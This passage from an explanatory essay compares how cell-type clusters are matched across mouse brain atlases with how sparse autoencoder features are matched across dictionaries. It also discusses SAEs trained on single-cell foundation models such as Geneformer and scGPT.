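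Many matches were also hard to distinguish from the next-best candidates. The average one-vs-best score was 0.60 with Allen clusters as the reference and 0.63 with Broad clusters. For reciprocal pairs it was above 0.65. A reciprocal best match can therefore be the best of several nearly equal candidates.

French and colleagues did not count how many clusters in one atlas correspond to a group of clusters in the other. They did try merging clusters, but this produced only slightly more reciprocal matches. Group matches are easier to see in three studies that had linked other data to the Allen clusters:

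| Data | Groups in the study | Allen clusters with a match | One-to-one matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) | 4,673 | 87.7% | 145 |
| Chromatin accessibility (which DNA is open for use) | 1,482 | 19.5% | Not given |
| RNA of neurons that project to the spinal cord | 76 | 291 clusters (5.5%) | 0 |

The methylation study could be said to confirm 88% of the Allen clusters, or less than 3% if matches must be one-to-one. Only 32 clusters had a match in all three studies, fewer than the 49 expected by chance. That low number is weak evidence about which clusters are real, because the spinal study covered only a small selection of neurons. Without the spinal study, 934 clusters had a match in both remaining studies, slightly more than the 889 expected by chance.

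### Why marker genes were not enough

Biologists often identify a cell type by a few marker genes that are especially active in it. Both atlases list markers for their clusters, with a median of four genes per cluster. For each cluster, French and colleagues ranked all cells by the average activity of its markers. The cluster's own cells usually ranked high, with mean AUROCs of 0.95 for the Allen atlas and 0.93 for the Broad atlas.

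Yet for about 94% of clusters in each atlas, some other cluster scored even higher on the markers. When the intended cluster was compared only with the highest-scoring other cluster, the mean AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.28, well below chance. Part of this drop comes from the method, because picking the highest scorer from thousands of other clusters favours those that score above the intended one. But the drop also confirms that four genes are rarely enough to separate similar clusters.

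Markers were even less useful for matching the atlases. Only 30 pairs of clusters had significantly overlapping marker lists after a strict correction for 23 million comparisons, and 1,826 pairs did after a looser one. This is consistent with the earlier finding that cell identity is spread over many genes. Two analyses can choose different markers for the same cells, and two similar clusters can share the few genes on either list.

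The cells' positions in the brain provided an independent check, because neither the clustering nor MetaNeighbor had used them. A separate experiment had recorded the location and gene activity of about 4.3 million cells in brain slices. The centres of reciprocally matched clusters were 0.43 mm apart on average, compared with 0.95 mm for the next-closest clusters and 3.12 mm for pairs matched by markers. So the reciprocal matches contain real information, even where their one-vs-best scores are modest.

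Agreement also varied between brain regions. Reciprocal pairs were common in the cerebellum, where a single pair accounted for over 150,000 of the cells in the spatial data. They were rare in the hypothalamus, which has a much greater variety of neurons. French and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's granule cells use too few genes for an algorithm to split them into many small clusters. Agreement in a region can therefore be high because there are few ways to divide its cells.

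To see whether the pairs recur elsewhere, they compared the atlases with ten more mouse datasets. On average, 74% of the clusters in a dataset had a best match in the Allen or Broad atlas that belonged to a reciprocal pair. That is only about 11 percentage points above the 63% expected if best matches were random and independent between the two atlases, because around 40% of the clusters in each atlas belong to a pair.

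The two atlases differed in laboratory, mice, sampling of brain regions, type of material and clustering method, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. Some unmatched clusters may be real types that one group sampled poorly. Others may come from dividing cells into too many clusters, which French and colleagues consider likely for many small clusters. An earlier study, *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* (2021), applied MetaNeighbor to seven datasets from one brain region and found 70 highly replicable types, but less agreement at finer divisions.

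The Allen Institute has since combined the two datasets in its *Consensus Whole Mouse Brain integrated taxonomy*. It corrected for batch effects and reclustered 7.65 million cells and nuclei into 6,721 clusters. This gives researchers one list to work with, but it doesn't show that the clusters replicate, because both datasets were used to create them. Testing for replication requires data that wasn't used in the clustering.

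### Joining label sets into a tree

When one atlas has a cluster for T cells, a type of immune cell, and another divides them into CD4+ and CD8+ T cells, a one-to-one match loses information. In *Single-cell reference mapping to construct and extend cell-type hierarchies*, Michielsen, Lotfollahi and colleagues (2023) present treeArches, which places such labels in a tree:

1. A neural network maps all datasets into a shared space of 10 to 30 dimensions and reduces batch effects.
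2. For each dataset, a classifier learns to predict the labels from a cell's position in this space. By default, it uses the labels of the 50 nearest cells.
3. Each classifier predicts labels for the cells in the other datasets.
4. If two labels predict each other, they become one node in the tree. If the cells of several narrow types all receive the same broad label, the narrow types become its children.

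The classifier can also reject a cell, and if it rejects most cells of a type, the type is added to the tree as a new one. It may reject a cell because the predicted label is too uncertain (a probability below 0.5), because the cell is too far from its nearest neighbours, or because the cell fits the main patterns of variation in the known data too poorly. Only the last two suggest an unknown type. An uncertain label can also mean that the cell resembles several known types.

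Michielsen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets from blood and bone marrow. They merged some labels so that the datasets had different resolutions and the correct tree was known. The method correctly placed all nine types in the most detailed dataset and seven of eight in another, and it added new branches for six types that occurred in only one dataset. A method that has to match everything will hide missing types. When they turned off rejection, for example, red blood cells from the bone marrow became a subtype of a group of immune cells.

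The one misplaced type was labelled "megakaryocyte progenitor" in all three datasets. Marker genes suggested that the cells with this label were early red blood cells in the bone marrow dataset and platelets in the others, which would mean the tree had separated different cells that shared a name.

Small clusters and clusters with uncertain boundaries were harder to match. When the researchers added a fourth dataset, treeArches correctly placed 10 of the dataset's 12 cell types, and the other two had only 21 and 18 cells. Changing the rejection thresholds sometimes turned a perfect match into a parent–child relation, so such a relation isn't always evidence of a biological subtype.

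### Choosing among rival clusterings

Researchers can also have several clusterings of the same cells, from different resolutions, algorithms or types of measurement. *Decision level integration of unimodal and multimodal single cell data with scTriangulate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing between them cell by cell. The software scores each cluster on whether its cells are closest to its own average, whether it has exclusive markers, and whether a classifier can tell it from the others.

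For each cell, scTriangulate then treats the clusterings as players in a cooperative game. It calculates each clustering's Shapley value, which is the average amount a player adds to the coalitions it could join, and gives the cell its label from the clustering with the highest value. If only a small remnant of a cluster survives, the software reassigns the remnant's cells to other clusters. The final result can therefore combine a broad cluster from one resolution with narrow clusters from another.

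This differs from consensus clustering, which looks for groups that most clusterings agree on. Li and colleagues simulated five cell populations, two of them very similar, and supplied four clusterings that were each partly wrong. Their method recovered all five populations, while three consensus methods did not. Most clusterings can share the same mistake, and a correct division may appear in only one of them.

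On human blood cells, scTriangulate combined nine clusterings, with 11 to 38 clusters each, into 19 populations. These agreed with a reference atlas better than the results of the other methods tested. But the method calculates its stability scores from the same data that produced the clusters. As Yousef and colleagues note about markers, such scores can be high for any division an algorithm imposes, because the clusters will differ in the genes used to separate them. A clustering that scores well therefore still needs to be tested on new data.

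### Testing for over-splitting with a second measurement

One such test uses another kind of measurement on the same cells. DNA methylation adds small chemical marks to DNA that help control which genes a cell uses. In *Single nucleus multi-omics identifies human cortical cell regulatory genome diversity*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured both RNA and methylation in single nuclei from the human cortex. They reasoned that a real cell type should appear in both measurements, whereas a division caused by noise in one should not appear in the other.

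They clustered 3,898 neurons by methylation at increasing resolutions and checked each clustering against the RNA. For $n$ held-out cells, the error is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert r_j - \bar r_{c(j)} \rVert^2$$

where $r_j$ is the RNA profile of cell $j$ and $\bar r_{c(j)}$ is the average RNA profile of the training cells in its methylation cluster. With too few clusters, the averages are too general. With too many, each average rests on few cells and is noisy. The error was lowest at roughly 20 to 50 clusters, and the reverse test, from RNA clusters to methylation, also supported this range.

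These numbers are not an estimate of how many types of neurons exist. Suppose a cluster with $m$ training cells has an RNA variance of $\sigma^2$ within each half, and the true averages of its two halves lie at a distance $\delta$ from the overall average. Splitting the cluster removes an error of about $\delta^2$ but adds about $\sigma^2/m$, because each new average uses half as many cells. The split therefore reduces the held-out error only if

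$$\delta^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

With ten times as many cells, the test could detect differences about a third as large. An atlas of four million cells could therefore have many more than 50 clusters, but those clusters would still have to pass such a test.

Luo and colleagues also scored individual clusters for over-splitting. For each cell, they found the other cells whose RNA best matched its methylation, and calculated the share of these matches that belonged to a different cluster. One of 17 major clusters and 10 of 52 subclusters scored at least 0.6. If an algorithm split a uniform population in half at random, about half of each cell's matches would be in the other cluster, for a score of about 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 could therefore miss some arbitrary splits.

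Their test for under-splitting checks whether a cell's methylation fits its own RNA better than the RNA of other cells in its cluster, which it shouldn't if the cluster is uniform. In the major clusters it did fit better, so these still contained differences visible in both measurements. The subclusters were closer to uniform. Splitting further thus reduced under-splitting but increased over-splitting, so the dispute between lumpers and splitters is about a trade-off that can be measured.

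The paired data also show how reliably separate methylation and RNA atlases can be matched. Luo and colleagues had software match the two measurements as if they came from different cells. The best method put a nucleus's RNA and methylation in the same major cluster 87% of the time, but in the same subcluster only 63%. Some of the ambiguity between the mouse brain methylation atlas and the Allen clusters could therefore come from the matching, even if both describe the same types.

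### Types, states and gradients

Even a cluster that replicates may not be a cell type. A cell can change its gene activity for a few hours while it divides or responds to a signal, and most biologists would call this a cell state. In the blood data, treeArches treated one dataset's dendritic cells as a subtype of another's. Michielsen and colleagues compared the cells inside and outside the match and found that 85 genes were more active in the cells outside it. Of these genes, 41 were linked to cell division, so the cells outside the match were probably dividing cells of the same type. For three other supposed subtypes, almost no genes differed.

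*Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (Miller, Gouwens and colleagues, 2020) describes the retina as a favourable case, where a neuron's shape, connections and gene activity often indicate the same type. In the rest of the brain, neurons of one shape can belong to several genetic types, and one genetic type can include several shapes. Gene activity also varies gradually with a cell's depth and position in the cortex, in addition to differing between types.

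Clustering can't show whether such variation has natural boundaries. If cells are spread evenly along a gradient, two laboratories that each ask for three clusters may both cut it into thirds. Their clusters would match one-to-one even though the boundaries are arbitrary. If one laboratory asked for four clusters instead, the match would become ambiguous, although the cells were the same. The methylation test has the same limitation, because cutting a gradient reduces the error whenever RNA and methylation both vary along it. Researchers therefore also have to check for gaps between clusters, or at least for fewer cells near the boundaries.

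### Common names and a corrected type

Laboratories have often given clusters names such as "Interneuron 1", which mean nothing outside a single study. Miller and colleagues proposed a common system modelled on how geneticists track genes across versions of a genome. Each clustering gets an ID that contains its date, and each cluster in that clustering gets its own ID. For example, the ID of the Allen Institute's *whole mouse brain consensus* (2025) is CCN202510310. A cluster can have several informal names but at most one "aligned" name, which links it to corresponding clusters in other studies and in an agreed reference.

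The system calls clusters "provisional cell types", and the separate IDs let researchers correct a name without losing track of which cells it referred to. Determining which clusters correspond requires other methods, such as MetaNeighbor. The recommended names for inhibitory neurons in the cortex are based on characteristic genes, although a gene may be characteristic of different cells in different species.

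Atlases of humans and other primates include a group of interneurons named after the gene *PAX6*. Mouse atlases had no such group, so it was unclear whether mice lacked these cells or the atlases had given them other names. In a 2026 correction, *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass*, Werner, Suresh and colleagues used MetaNeighbor to select clusters that replicated across eight mouse datasets. They then compared these clusters with nine primate groups, using the one-vs-best score to test each match against its closest rival.

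All nine primate groups, including Pax6, had a match in mice. The mouse clusters that matched Pax6 had been divided among three groups, Sncg, Lamp5 and Vip, also named after genes. They included nearly all the Sncg clusters and some of the Lamp5 and Vip clusters. The reassigned Lamp5 and Vip clusters resembled each other more than they resembled the rest of their old groups, which supports the new classification.

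Looking for the *PAX6* gene alone would have found only part of the group, because in mice it is active mainly in the former Lamp5 cells. *SNCG* was even more misleading, because it marks the old Sncg group in mice but in primates is more active in interneurons with a different developmental origin. Combining even ten markers gave much more consistent results than using one.

The correction was less clear for the primate Sncg group. It replicated well across primate datasets, but its best match in mice was an unusual set of Vip clusters that shared few of its markers. Werner and colleagues suggest that the group evolved in primates from Vip-like cells. When a species lacks a cell type, the best match found there can therefore be that type's nearest relative.

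Electrical and spatial measurements did not clearly separate the corrected groups. Pax6 cells had slightly faster electrical pulses than related interneurons, but the new labels explained only a little more of the electrical variation than the old ones. The cells' positions in the brain did not match the groups either. Werner and colleagues argue that replication of RNA patterns, especially across species, should be the first requirement for a cell type, because evolution has preserved such a pattern for millions of years. They think current electrical and spatial data may be too coarse to show the same divisions.

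A biologist who defines cell types by what cells do could object that a division with little visible effect on electrical behaviour or location only separates RNA profiles. The evidence for clean matches is also somewhat selective, because Werner and colleagues left out mouse clusters that fell between primate groups. Those clusters might be evolutionary intermediates, or the boundaries between the groups might be less sharp than the nine names imply.

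## Applying the atlas methods to features

Matching features between dictionaries raises many of the same problems as matching clusters between atlases, but nobody seems to have published a systematic transfer of the atlas methods to SAE features. The case for one is therefore an argument by analogy. Four methods look worth transferring: testing whether the best match is better than the next one, matching one feature to a group of features, checking splits with a second measurement, and keeping a shared reference with stable names. SAE researchers have already developed parts of each.

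### Comparing the best match with the next

In the mouse brain atlases, nearly every cluster had a close match, but by the one-vs-best score, the next candidate was often almost as good. The usual threshold for matching features doesn't detect such near-ties, because it only requires a cosine of 0.7, however close the runner-up is.

In a hypothetical example, feature A in one dictionary has a cosine of 0.82 with feature B and 0.80 with feature C, both in another dictionary. A and B pass the 0.7 rule, but a lead of 0.02 is too small to establish that B rather than C is A's counterpart. A rule that required a lead of 0.1 would reject the match.

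Running both SAEs on the same text can settle the question. Suppose A's activation has a correlation of 0.90 with B's and 0.03 with C's. Then B is the counterpart, and C merely points in a similar direction while firing on other tokens. Other correlations (also invented) would suggest different relations:

| A with B | A with C | B with C | Likely relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.00 | B is A's counterpart |
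| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | A has split into B and C |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | B and C are near-copies |

A feature can match one candidate much better than another without matching it closely. If A and B have the same overall strength, and the correlation approximates the cosine between their activations well, Li's formula gives a squared difference of $2 - 2 \times 0.82 \times 0.90 \approx 0.52$ between their contributions. The value for C is 1.95. B is the better candidate, but its value is above Li's limit of 0.25 for a good match, and even the best rescaling of B would only reduce it to 0.46.

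A closer equivalent of the one-vs-best score would be the probability that A is more active on a random token where B fires but C doesn't than on a random token where the reverse is true, counting ties as half. Scoring rare features this way would require a lot of text. Among the brain clusters, French and colleagues found a statistically significant one-vs-best score for 36% of reference clusters with more than 100 cells, but only 26% of smaller ones.

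Some existing methods are similar to the atlas methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) measures confidence by the gap between the best and second-best cosine, but it matches texts, not features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* uses mutual nearest neighbours, the equivalent of reciprocal best matches, as its main measure because this is the most conservative of the three measures it reports. Exclusive matching is stricter about competing matches because it allows no second partner above the threshold.

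When Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on different text, exclusive matching hardly changed the result. It matched 25% to 57% of directions, compared with 26% to 59% for maximum matching. Close competing matches therefore seem to be rare between dictionaries of equal width, and features may be easier to tell apart than neighbouring brain clusters. However, exclusive matching would still accept a feature with a cosine of 0.71 to its match and 0.69 to another feature.

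Rivals should be more common when the dictionaries differ in width. Peng and colleagues discuss a large Anthropic dictionary in which the Golden Gate Bridge feature lies close to features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, while a smaller dictionary has a broader San Francisco feature. That broad feature could have several good candidates in the large dictionary, and choosing one would hide the split.

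### Matching one feature with a group

In treeArches, several narrow cell types can become the children of a broad one. A similar rule for features would find matches that one-to-one methods miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature fires on 1,000 tokens. Three features in a wider dictionary fire on 400, 350 and 200 of these tokens, with no overlap, and on no other tokens. If all four features are rare and fire with constant strength, the highest correlation between the original and any one of the three is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, below the threshold. But the three together cover 95% of the tokens and have a correlation of 0.97 with the original.

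To find such groups, researchers could measure how often each feature fires when the other does. If both rates are high, the features match one-to-one. If the narrow feature nearly always fires with the broad one, but the broad one often fires without it, the narrow feature is a candidate child. The group should also include the broad feature's own successor, since absorption may have left that successor firing on only some of the broad feature's tokens. If no group covers most of the tokens the original feature fired on, researchers should leave that feature unmatched.

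Several parts of this procedure exist. Stitching groups features from two dictionaries by cosine similarity, and *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* describes clusters of related features within a dictionary, called "feature families". *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) tested a form of optimal transport that lets a feature partially match several others. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) sorts each model's features into the same number of groups before comparing models, because a model with more features has more chances to match. A method that builds parent–child matches between dictionaries and can also reject them seems to be missing.

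Groups of features may not explain much of the disagreement between seeds. Li matched features one-to-one and also tried replacing each feature with up to eight features from the other SAE, or with a weighted sum of all of them. In the setting with the most successful matches, single partners reproduced the effect of removing the original feature in 1,790 of 2,560 cases, small groups in 1,795 and weighted sums in 1,852. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 features whose single match was weak, and weighted sums succeeded for at most 11 of them.

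So most of the features that failed to recur had not simply split into parts. But within each setting, Li's SAEs all had the same width, and groups should matter more when one dictionary is wider than the other. A larger group can also fit a feature by chance. Li reduced this risk by fitting the replacements on one set of images and testing them on another. Comparing them with random groups of equal size and firing frequency would reduce it further.

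### Checking splits with a second measurement

Luo and colleagues used DNA methylation to check clusters based on RNA. For features, the second measurement could be a feature's effect on the model's output or the weights that connect it to later layers.

The over-splitting test could work as follows for features. At each token where a parent feature fires, one would remove the parent's direction from the activation and measure the change in the next-token scores. One would then predict this change on new tokens, first from the average change for the whole parent and then from the average for the relevant child. If the children's averages predict better, the split reflects a difference in how the output responds. As with cells, detecting a rare child requires either a large difference or many examples.

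The held-out test would give weaker evidence than swapping siblings, because the children might occur in different kinds of text, where the output would respond differently even if later layers ignored the distinction between them. Researchers could use the held-out test to screen thousands of splits and swap siblings only in the doubtful cases.

The second measurement is also less independent of the first than methylation is of RNA, because a feature's effect on the output depends on the same activations that the SAE learned from. Li compared two features' contributions at the layer itself, taking both direction and firing into account, and found that this predicted whether removing them would have matching effects for about 99% of pairs. In one setting, the comparison took 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers took 1.08 seconds.

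The output test therefore adds little to that comparison, although it found exceptions. One pair had a squared difference of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, even on images Li had not used to find it. The output test adds much more to a comparison of weights alone. In the middle layer of the image model DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs had different effects even though their decoder and encoder cosines were both above 0.7. As a control, Li shuffled the partners among trained features, and none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed.

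A check used on the brain atlases would be more independent. French and colleagues compared their matched clusters on 17,450 genes that they had not used for matching. On average, a gene's pattern across the clusters in one atlas was more similar to its own pattern in the other atlas than to the patterns of about 95% of genes there. The equivalent for features would be to match them on one domain of text and compare them on another.

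Researchers increasingly test matches by their effects. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a 2026 benchmark that compares methods for matching features across seeds. It tests the matches by removing features and by substituting one for another. Researchers have not yet applied such tests systematically to splits.

### A reference dictionary with versions

Features already have IDs, as brain-cell clusters do, but no "aligned" names that link them across studies. For example, feature 28666 in one dictionary for Pythia-70M has its own page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, but that number does not identify the same feature in other dictionaries. The page gives an automatic explanation, "terms related to cell types and characteristics in biological contexts", and lists features with similar directions.

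A reference dictionary would supply the missing aligned names. Its maintainers would fix the model, the layer and a collection of text, then record each feature's direction, its activations on that text and the runs in which it recurred. Researchers with a new dictionary would match each of its features to one or more reference features, or mark it as unmatched. Unmatched features could enter a later version once other runs had found them. Old IDs would remain valid when a feature was split or merged.

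Two existing dictionaries could serve as a starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled recurring features from many seeds, and Peng and colleagues described the features of small dictionaries as sums of features from their widest one. Peng and colleagues' approach shows why a reference has to store activations as well as directions. The feature for "transform" was partly made up of the direction for the general idea of change, but many texts that activated the "change" feature did not activate "transform".

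In a hierarchy, even the directions are not fixed. Let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the directions of a parent and a child, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ their strengths. If the child fires only when the parent does, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

Both sides give the same activation, and both features fire on the same inputs, but the child has a different direction. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are perpendicular and $\lambda = 2$, the cosine between the child's two possible directions is only 0.45. Comparing directions would rule out a child that fires on exactly the right inputs.

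The feature directions in a reference for one model also can't be reused in another model. *Same Concept, Different Directions* found a related problem within models that represent both images and text. Image and text features that were active together on paired examples tended to have more similar directions, but these were still far from identical.

Shared names would make studies easier to compare but, like the consensus taxonomy of the mouse brain, they would not be evidence of replication. New SAEs would also have to start from their own random weights rather than the reference's, because shared initial weights inflate the number of matches.

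### Where the analogy breaks down

Biologists usually assign a cell to one type, while an SAE may represent an activation with a hundred features. MetaNeighbor's voting relies on each cell having one label, so a version for features would need a separate vote for each feature. A gene programme, a set of genes that a cell uses together for a task such as dividing, may be a closer biological equivalent of a feature than a cell type is. Cells of many types can run the same programme, and one cell can run several at once.

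Cells also exist before anyone clusters them, so even a doubtful cluster contains real cells. Two laboratories may disagree about whether to split a group of neurons, but they agree that the neurons are there and can count them. For an SAE, the equivalent of the cell is the activation. It is only a hypothesis that an activation is a sum of separate parts, and training produces features whether or not the hypothesis is true, so a doubtful feature may be only a direction that lowered the loss.

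Cell types can be classified using their history, because they develop from earlier cells and related species inherited many of them from a common ancestor. This shared ancestry is why Werner and colleagues give so much weight to replication across species. Two separately trained language models have no common ancestor, so their agreement has to come from similar text, objectives or designs. A model and a copy pruned by deleting some of its weights do share an origin, but their agreement may be inherited. The closest equivalent to tracing a cell type's development would be to follow a feature through the network's training.

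Features are easier to study than cells in one respect. Sequencing destroys a cell, so biologists have to compare altered cells with other, unaltered ones. Researchers can rerun a network on the same input, change a single feature and observe the exact difference in the output. But they still have to choose which direction to change, so precise interventions don't solve the problem of finding the right units.

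### SAEs trained on models of cells

The two fields overlap in research on single-cell foundation models such as Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation, which are neural networks trained on gene activity in millions of cells, much as language models are trained on text. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT and found about 107,000 live features in total. A blog post about this work, *sparse autoencoders for single cell models*, argues that biology has a ground truth that language lacks, because decades of experiments have established what many genes do.

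For each feature, Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes that activated it most with five databases of biological processes and interactions. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer features and 29% to 34% of scGPT features had at least one significant association. These included features for cell division and DNA repair.

Requiring only one significant association per feature is a lenient criterion. In *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, about 64% of SAE features for another model, AIDO.Cell, had a significant association, but so did about 34% of the raw activations. In one scGPT layer, Kendiukhov found that 99% of features were associated with at least one cell type. A one-vs-best score would show how many of these features distinguish their cell type from its closest relative.

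Removing features gave stronger evidence for Geneformer. For 50 features with known associations, the median effect on the associated genes was 2.36 times the effect on other genes. For scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which means no specificity, but the scGPT test used an activity of 1 for every gene because the original values were missing.

The features mostly did not reflect how genes control each other. Kendiukhov used data from an experiment that had reduced the activity of 100 genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. At least one Geneformer feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes. But the changed features matched the known target genes of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors.

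The first SAE was trained on a single line of leukaemia cells, so Kendiukhov trained another on cells from several tissues. With the second SAE, 5 of 48 transcription factors passed, and none of them was among the three that had passed before. Random sets of three and five factors drawn from the 48 would have no overlap 71% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the same factors tend to pass again.

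Kendiukhov attributes the limit to Geneformer rather than to the SAE's training data. That is plausible, but both dictionaries came from the same kind of SAE, which could have missed the information both times. Training a classifier directly on the activations would help show whether they contain it. The list of known targets is also incomplete, so some correct responses may have been counted as failures.

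Known biology is ground truth about cells rather than about the network. A network may represent a laboratory's technical quirks, and a feature for those quirks would be a model concept even though no biological database lists it. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports both biological and technical signals in scGPT and scFoundation. Many features contained information about cell types across several studies, but often did not combine it into one general representation. In a later analysis of one Geneformer layer, described in the blog post, 8 of the 20 features with the most connections to later layers had no known association.

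Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) came closest to comparing atlases in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*. They trained separate TopK SAEs on two collections of human immune cells, with about 592,000 and 330,000 cells, and matched the decoder directions one-to-one. They did this for scGPT and scVI, a smaller model, and found closer matches for scVI.

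Part of that difference may come from geometry. The scVI dictionaries had 500 features in 50 dimensions, and the scGPT dictionaries had 5,000 in 512. By a rough calculation, the closest of 500 random directions has a cosine of about 0.4 with a given direction in 50 dimensions, while the closest of 5,000 has a cosine of only about 0.16 in 512. The two collections also differed in which genes were measured or supplied to the models, and the two sets of scGPT input genes shared only 250. A disagreement could therefore come from the input genes as well as from the cells or the SAE.

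Closely matched features often shared only a few of their ten most important genes, although their interpretations were similar. One pair shared none, but their top genes belonged to the same family. Marker genes in the brain atlases posed a similar problem. Nearly half of the features had no clear interpretation from either an immunologist or an automatic comparison with known biological processes, so their matches had no second check from biology.

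Claye and colleagues tested stability across datasets but did not separate the effect of the dataset from that of the seed, and Kendiukhov reports no comparison between seeds. A more informative experiment would train many SAEs on one single-cell model, changing only the seed, and compare stable and unstable features that fire equally often. If the stable features matched known processes more often and had more specific effects when removed, recurrence across seeds would be useful evidence about what a feature represents. Otherwise, recurrence might tell us more about how SAEs are trained than about the model.
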